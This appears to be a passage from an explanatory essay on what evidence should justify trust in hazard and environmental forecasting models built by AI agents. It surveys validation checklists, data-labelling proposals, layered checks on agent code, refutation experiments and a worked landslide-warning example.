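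Old measurements can still be linked to data the model has used. Newspapers probably reported the largest floods, so a language model may have been trained on reports of exactly the events that matter most. A reanalysis such as ERA5, which begins in 1940, may already contain other measurements of the same storms. A model can also fail on the old record and still work today, because a gauge may have moved or a town may have replaced fields that once absorbed rain.

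Geological archives go back much further. Earthquakes leave broken layers in the soil across a fault, and floods leave layers of sediment. Suppose trenches across a fault reveal ten large earthquakes in 1,500 years. If these occurred independently, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 4.8 to 18.4, so the true average gap could be from about 80 to 310 years. This is enough to reject a model that predicts one every 1,000 years, but not to test a forecast for next month. The dates may be uncertain by decades, and two earthquakes close together in time can look like one. Geologists also tend to dig where they expect to find signs of earthquakes, which can make earthquakes seem more frequent than they are.

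Old records can also improve models. Iturrieta and colleagues found that the best forecasts in the Italian experiment used catalogues covering more than 100 years and information about faults. Taroni and colleagues had seen a similar pattern after five years, when most models based only on recent instrumental records did poorly, probably because the Emilia sequence struck an area that had been quiet in recent decades. Data used to build a model can no longer test it independently, so a modeller must choose how to use a recovered record.

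### Using forecasts during a test

If a model works but nobody uses it during a ten-year test, people may die who could have been warned. The strength of this objection to waiting depends on what people would do with the forecasts. Acting on the warnings for the Whakaari volcano would have meant closing the island to visitors on 14 days a year. Even if the chance of an eruption during a warning were 2% instead of 8%, few people would want to take tourists into the crater. Evacuating a city on the same evidence would be much harder to justify, because evacuation can cause deaths and people may ignore the next warning.

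Agencies already use forecasts that are still being tested. Taroni and colleagues report that Italy's earthquake institute sends weekly forecasts to the civil protection department in a pilot scheme that uses only models CSEP is still testing. Wallace Hogsett of the US National Hurricane Center says in a National Weather Service Q&A that the centre and its partners tested AI models thoroughly before forecasters began using them as guidance in the 2025 season. The centre continued to issue its own forecasts, which can be compared directly with those from the models. Slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency, show that for Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 the official track forecast beat nearly all the models, and Google DeepMind's model was as good or slightly better.

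A short trial before any use is worthwhile even when a full test would take decades, because large faults show up quickly. The Italian model with the bug forecast an average of about 18 earthquakes a day, but Italy had 97 in five years. Comparing the forecasts with the catalogue for a few weeks would probably have revealed the problem. Evidence of modest skill takes longer to collect, but people can take cheap precautions without it.

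Using forecasts during a test can make its results less reliable. If developers revise a model after every failure, no version runs long enough to build up a record, so they should keep the original running alongside the new one. People's responses can also change the outcome. If a dam operator lowers a reservoir because of a flood forecast and the town downstream stays dry, a correct forecast will look like a false alarm. The model should be scored on the water flowing into the reservoir, which the operator can't change. Forecasts of no hazard can also give false reassurance. Until they have proved reliable, an agency can use the model to add precautions but should not use it to cancel any.

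## Validation standards: what evidence should justify how much trust

A journal editor, a mapping agency and an emergency manager may want to use the same model built by an AI agent, but they need different evidence before relying on it. Most existing standards specify what researchers should report and leave readers to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. Newer proposals would also change the data that agents use, the tools they can run and the tests their claims must pass.

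### A checklist for machine-learning studies

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, set out 32 items for any study that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. The project's website, *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024), shows that the 19 authors work in fields such as computer science, sociology and psychology, and none in environmental science. The items still cover many of the problems that environmental data cause. Among other things, researchers should:

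- name the population or area that the claim is about and explain why the data represent it
- describe every model they trained and how they chose the one they report
- justify the baselines
- show that they prepared the data and built the model using only training data, explain how they handled duplicate or related records, and justify every predictor
- give uncertainty estimates and name the conditions in which they don't expect the findings to hold

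The leakage items fill a gap, because Kapoor and Narayanan had found that earlier checklists did not address leakage.

REFORMS has no pass mark. A team could honestly complete all 32 items for a flood model tested on four floods, and readers would still have to decide whether four is enough. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that comparing predictions with later outcomes is a better test than a checklist when the comparison is easy to make, as with daily weather forecasts.

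### Guidelines in ecology and Earth science

*Standards for distribution models in biodiversity assessments* (Araujo, Anderson and Barbosa, 2019) sets out a grading system for models of where species live and uses it to score 400 studies from the previous 20 years on their data, model building and evaluation. Bronze is the minimum acceptable practice, silver is the best current practice with imperfect data, and gold is an aspiration that usually needs data and methods still under development (University of Copenhagen, 2019). Most studies scored poorly. Model building had improved markedly over time, but data and evaluation had improved less.

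These ecologists can also follow the ODMAP protocol, which is designed to show how each modelling decision serves the study's objective (Zurell, Franklin and colleagues, *A standard protocol for reporting species distribution models*). *A checklist for maximizing reproducibility of ecological niche models*, by Feng, Park and colleagues, is another list for the same kind of model.

Denolle Lab's *Best Practices for Machine Learning Papers in Geophysics* calls for three baselines: a traditional geophysical method, a simple machine-learning method such as logistic regression, and a modern one. It also calls for testing models that build earthquake catalogues on data from regions outside their training set. The baseline rule would have exposed the weakness of the 2018 aftershock neural network, since logistic regression matched its performance. The checklist labels the baselines "required for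 publication", but a research group can't impose that on journals.

Climate modellers need a different approach because nobody has observations of the future climate. In *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024) recommend testing AI climate models on simplified problems with known solutions, comparing them with physics-based models, and having a trusted independent party run the comparisons regularly. They also suggest checking whether the models reproduce known physical relationships. For example, theory implies that each degree of warming adds about 7% to the water vapour in the atmosphere but only 1–2% to global rainfall. A model that has only learned past weather could get this wrong. Passing such tests doesn't guarantee a good projection, since a model can conserve mass and energy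 and still warm too much or too little.

### Journal rules and their effects

Journals and ethics bodies agree that AI tools can't be authors and that humans remain accountable for AI-assisted research. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite policies to this effect from Nature Portfolio, the Committee on Publication Ethics and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. There is still no agreed way for reviewers to examine an analysis that an agent ran. Kuznetsov and colleagues want journals to extend their code-sharing rules to the agent's full record, which makes sense given how little an auditor could detect without trace logs.

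Code-sharing rules vary in strictness. Kapoor and colleagues describe three levels in a widely used set of guidelines. At the first level, researchers say whether their code and data are available. At the second, they deposit them in a trusted repository before publication. At the third, the journal reruns the analysis before publishing the paper.

Promises to share data later are unreliable. In one study that Kapoor and colleagues cite, 1,792 papers had offered data on request, but 93% of their authors did not provide them. Reproducing published results also takes a lot of work. The editors of a special issue on predicting children's lives spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

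Some evidence suggests that checklists change what researchers share. About half of the papers submitted in 2018 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. The organisers introduced a checklist in 2019 that recommended sharing without requiring it, and the figure rose to over 75%. The comparison has no control group, so part of the rise might have happened anyway. It also measures only whether researchers shared their code and data, not whether their analyses were correct.

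Researchers often ignore checklists that nobody enforces. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical text summaries by language models, draws on a review of 216 studies, of which 211 cited no reporting standard and 192 had a high risk of bias. Edmunds, Nogoy and colleagues (2026) say in *Integrating Machine Learning Standards in Disseminating Machine Learning Research* that the number and complexity of checklists make them hard to use in peer review, which may be part of the problem. Their publisher, GigaScience Press, therefore built DOME, a standard for machine learning in biology, into its reviewing process.

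### What research agents release and what others can verify

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys what the makers of such systems disclose. The survey screened 125 publications and examined 24 working systems in detail, most of them for computer-science research.

| Disclosure | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a human intervenes | 88% |
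| Code | 83% |
| Prompts | 71% |
| How the makers selected the reported results | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% |
| Any method for checking that a finding is new | 38% |

Ding and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the shortfall in the last two rows together with the lack of outside checks on results. Nine of the systems feed their results back into the next round of research. Only one, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates language-model agents, used a physical measurement to decide what to try next. Seven others used an internal score or an automated reviewer, and the last came with no evidence of how its feedback worked.

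The percentages are rough. A second person recoded ten systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the judgements about released material, but on only 60% of those about selection and novelty checks. That person worked from abstracts alone, which may explain some of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs, so 83% is an upper limit on the share of systems outsiders could rerun.

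Their checklist adds three requirements that they did not measure. Researchers should say where each baseline came from and how much tuning it received, use a reviewer separate from the system that produced the claim, and register and date their hypotheses before testing them.

### Data that carry their own instructions

Kuznetsov and colleagues trace many agent errors to knowledge that experienced researchers have but never publish in a form software can use, such as which simulation has a known fault. Many archives already follow the FAIR principles, which say that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An agent can still misuse FAIR data, so Kuznetsov and colleagues propose five further requirements, called AWARE:

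- Actionable: software can reach everything it needs, including the licence, without a person clicking through a web page.
- Well-described: a program can check the units, calendar, grid, cell areas and known faults.
- Auditable: each version has a permanent identifier and a record of its origin.
- Recipe-equipped: the data come with code for loading and handling them correctly, and with an expected result for testing that code.
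- Epistemically labelled: a label identifies the data as a simulation, reanalysis, satellite estimate or direct measurement, and lists valid comparisons.

Their sample record covers sea temperatures from one climate model. Its rules require spatial averages to use the cell areas and an ocean mask. An agent may compare the simulation's overall distribution of temperatures with observations, but not individual years, because the simulated El Niños occur in different years from the real ones. The record also flags an artificial drift from 1850 to 1870 for removal.

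Writing such records takes a lot of work. For one archive, the group had to rewrite 1,768 short descriptions to make the data searchable in plain language. Data producers also rarely publish the limits of their data. In a survey of 4,041 papers describing datasets, only 8% said how far the data could be generalised. If agents are allowed to use data only in the listed ways, they may have to ignore valuable datasets whose records are incomplete.

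### Bounded tools and layered validation

Better data descriptions aren't enough. In the river-basin study, the language models that wrote their own code received the same descriptions as those with checked tools. The faulty GPT-5 script even found the cell-area variable, but nothing forced it to use the land fraction correctly. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore want agents to work through bounded tools, which are small, tested operations that accept only specified inputs. For example, an averaging tool could stop with an error if the cell areas are missing.

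They would surround these tools with five layers of checks:

1. Before the agent's code runs, a program scans it for known mistakes, such as unweighted averages or invented results typed in as numbers.
2. The code uses library functions that handle units, masks and calendars correctly by default, and the system logs any exception.
3. During the run, automatic tests stop the analysis if, say, moving rainfall to a new grid changes the total.
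4. Reviewer agents built on different language models rerun the work and criticise it.
5. The system saves the code, data versions, tool calls and software environment with the result.

A person still approves costly or irreversible actions and the release of any scientific result. The layers can miss an error that nobody has written a rule for. The fourth layer is weaker than it looks because different language models often make the same mistake. Saving everything helps others rerun an analysis, but rerunning it also reproduces any bugs.

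Kuznetsov and colleagues advise starting with one common task for which a named scientist supplies the correct answer. Before expanding, the data centre should show that the rate of silent errors, meaning wrong results that look plausible, is below an agreed limit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an agent would need to complete 59 independent tasks without a silent error, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1%, it would need to complete 299.

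The evidence for the full proposal is still thin. The rise in success from 5% to 82% came from one study, which tested only the tools. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest testing the data records by giving the same agent and tools ordinary FAIR data in one condition and AWARE data in the other, then counting the silent errors and unnecessary refusals.

### Experiments designed to refute a claim

A finding could pass all these checks and still be a coincidence. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents succeed at programming because each test eliminates wrong programs, whereas reanalysing a fixed dataset mostly adds more plausible explanations. They conclude that an agent's findings in the empirical sciences are hypotheses, not publishable conclusions, unless experiments confirm them.

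Two agents analyzed the same American health survey. One was told to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first found that the depression score fell by 0.045 points for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second found a rise of 0.005 points per 10 nmol/L, with an interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060.

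The second interval includes the first agent's estimate, although Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting. The second agent's analysis was mainly less precise, with an interval about 2.4 times as wide, and the agent reported this imprecision as a lack of evidence. Both agents were also following instructions, so the demonstration shows how easily a user can steer an agent, not how often agents go wrong without such instructions.

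They recommend having agents try to refute each claim as well as support it, by proposing other explanations and running the checks most likely to break the result. Researchers used to have a reasonable excuse for skipping such checks because they took time, but if an agent can produce an analysis quickly, it can try to refute it just as quickly. Journals could require a runnable copy of each analysis, and reviewers could use their own agents to test it.

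Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, an agent system that runs a series of such tests and combines the results without raising the rate of false positives. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. One common conversion is

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

so a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71. The agent multiplies the e-values as it goes. If the hypothesis is false, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many tests the agent runs. Two results with p = 0.01 give 25, which is enough. But each test must remain valid whatever the earlier ones showed, and that is hard to ensure if every test uses the same 34 years of rainfall.

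POPPER also uses only existing databases, so Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments too. Environmental scientists can rarely experiment on a whole river basin, but they can make new observations where two explanations lead to different predictions.

### Whether past data can be enough

Taken literally, Fa and Culjak's rule would class most of climate science as hypotheses. They write mainly about biomedicine, where a clinical trial is often possible. Ullrich and colleagues start from cases where a decisive experiment is impossible, so confidence has to come from many indirect tests.

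The evidence needed to trust a claim depends on what the claim is about. If an agent reports that a river's flow fell between 1980 and 2020, the record of those years is the direct evidence, and waiting for data from 2030 adds nothing. A claim about future events is harder to support with past data, but a very large effect can be credible even if the model was chosen as the best of many. If a useless model had a one-in-a-million chance of matching a result, the chance that any of 10,000 useless models matched it would be at most 1%, assuming that no information about the result leaked into the models.

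Modest selection or a lucky period can easily produce a small improvement, as happened with the hybrid earthquake models in California. It is therefore reasonable to accept past data as evidence for a large effect, after careful checks for leakage, but to insist on new data for a small one.

### Whether agents should meet a stricter standard

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper, argues that peer review relies on people being able to question and punish contributors, and that they can do neither to agents. Kuznetsov and colleagues add that an agent can repeat one mistake across a thousand analyses without a colleague noticing. In *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind, which itself builds such agents, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

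But people make the same errors. Kapoor and Narayanan began listing papers with leakage before research agents were common, and a flood forecast is no more accurate just because a person wrote the code. A rule that applied only to agents would also encourage researchers to understate how much an agent had done.

Much of the case for strictness rests on the number of ideas tested. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses at the usual 5% level with 80% power. If 100 are true, they get 80 correct findings and 45 false ones, so 64% are right. If an agent generates ideas less selectively and only ten of its 1,000 are true, it gets eight correct findings and about 50 false ones, so only 14% are right. The same p-value is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from an indiscriminate search, whether a person or an agent ran it.

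This favours one standard of evidence for everyone, adjusted for the size of the search. Disclosure requirements can differ, however. It is fair to require complete logs from agents because their software can record every attempt automatically, while a person would have to remember the attempts and write them down.

### Standards graded by use

Kuznetsov and colleagues already set the level of human approval according to risk, and Zurell and colleagues tie the evaluation of a model to its purpose. We can extend the same principle to evidence by requiring more of it when an error would do more harm. An all-clear would then need stronger evidence than a hypothesis, because a wrong all-clear can kill people while a wrong hypothesis wastes some research time.

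The main objection is that people use results for purposes their makers didn't intend. For example, a planner may use an exploratory landslide map to approve houses. A label that records the map's valid uses, as in AWARE, would help if it stayed attached to the map, but nobody can force people to read it.

The table gives the minimum evidence for each kind of claim. "Established" means at least one research community already works this way. "Synthesis" means the entry combines results and proposals from several sources and is not an adopted rule.

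| Claim | Minimum evidence | What this leaves untested | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| This idea is worth testing | Rerunnable code, a count of the analyses tried, a negative control and a serious attempt at refutation | Whether the pattern is a coincidence | Synthesis |
| This happened during the period of record | An independent reanalysis, with uncertainty based on the effective sample size | Faults in the measurements, and the cause | Adjusting for autocorrelation is established; requiring a reanalysis is synthesis |
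| This map is accurate | A probability sample or, failing that, splits matched to the map and a marked area of applicability | Places outside that area, and changes since the survey | Probability sampling is established; the fallback is synthesis |
| This model forecasts better than the current one | A comparison with the current model and a simple baseline on data withheld from the whole search | Conditions absent from the test years, and the developers' knowledge of past events | Baselines and separate test data are established; withholding data from an agent's whole search is synthesis |
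| The climate will respond in this way | Physical-consistency tests, simplified cases and comparison with physics-based models | Whether the real climate will respond in the same way | Established for physics-based models; a proposal for AI models |
| People should act on this warning | A prospective record under fixed rules, a comparison with current warnings and human approval | Events larger than any on record, and how people respond | Prospective testing is established in earthquake research; requiring it before warnings is synthesis |

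The last row is a minimum for relying on a warning system alone. Cheap precautions need less evidence.

### A landslide forecast with 40 events

Suppose an agent builds a daily landslide warning model for a mountain district with 40 recorded landslides over 20 years. It tries 300 models and reports that the best one, tested with random splits, catches 36 of the 40 landslides and issues warnings on 18 days a year. The 95% interval for this 90% hit rate is 76% to 97%.

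The 40 landslides happened in only 12 storms, each lasting a day, so a random split puts landslides from the same storm in both the training and test data. The district's engineers have the agent repeat its entire search, holding out blocks of whole years. The chosen models now catch 10 of the 12 storms, and the interval for the catch rate widens to 52–98%. Random warnings on 18 days a year would catch about 0.6 storms on average, so the models clearly have some skill.

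The engineers then try a simple baseline that issues a warning whenever three-day rainfall passes a fixed level, set to give the same number of warning days as the agent's model. The baseline catches eight storms, and the agent's model caught those eight and two more. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a one-in-four chance that both of the extra storms favoured the agent's model. The engineers can say that the model predicts landslides, but not that it does so better than the baseline.

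The model's results do suggest a hypothesis. In both extra storms, moderate rain fell on soil that was already wet, so wet soil may allow moderate rain to trigger a landslide. The engineers can test this without waiting for a landslide by putting water-pressure sensors in a few slopes, because moderate rain falls on wet soil several times a year. If the pressure rises no more than it does when the same rain falls on dry soil, the explanation is probably wrong. If it rises more, the explanation remains plausible, although the sensors can't show that the slope would fail.

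Publishing a map of dangerous slopes would take different evidence. People mostly report landslides that block roads, so the model may have learned where the roads are. The engineers could pick slopes at random from the whole district and look for landslide scars in aerial photographs. Old scars may have grown over, so this would test the model's predictions of where landslides happen better than its predictions of how often they happen.

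For public warnings, the district should run the model beside the rainfall rule and have someone else store both sets of forecasts. The evidence would be convincing if the model caught five storms that the rule missed and the rule caught none that the model missed, since equally good methods would produce that result 3% of the time. At the past rate of two such storms in 20 years, collecting five would take about 50 years.

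In the meantime, a landslide would occur on about one warning day in 36. That rate justifies inspecting a road, but probably not evacuating a village. The district should keep issuing the rainfall rule's warnings even on days when the new model forecasts no danger, because a model that caught 10 out of 12 storms could still miss almost half of such storms in the long run.
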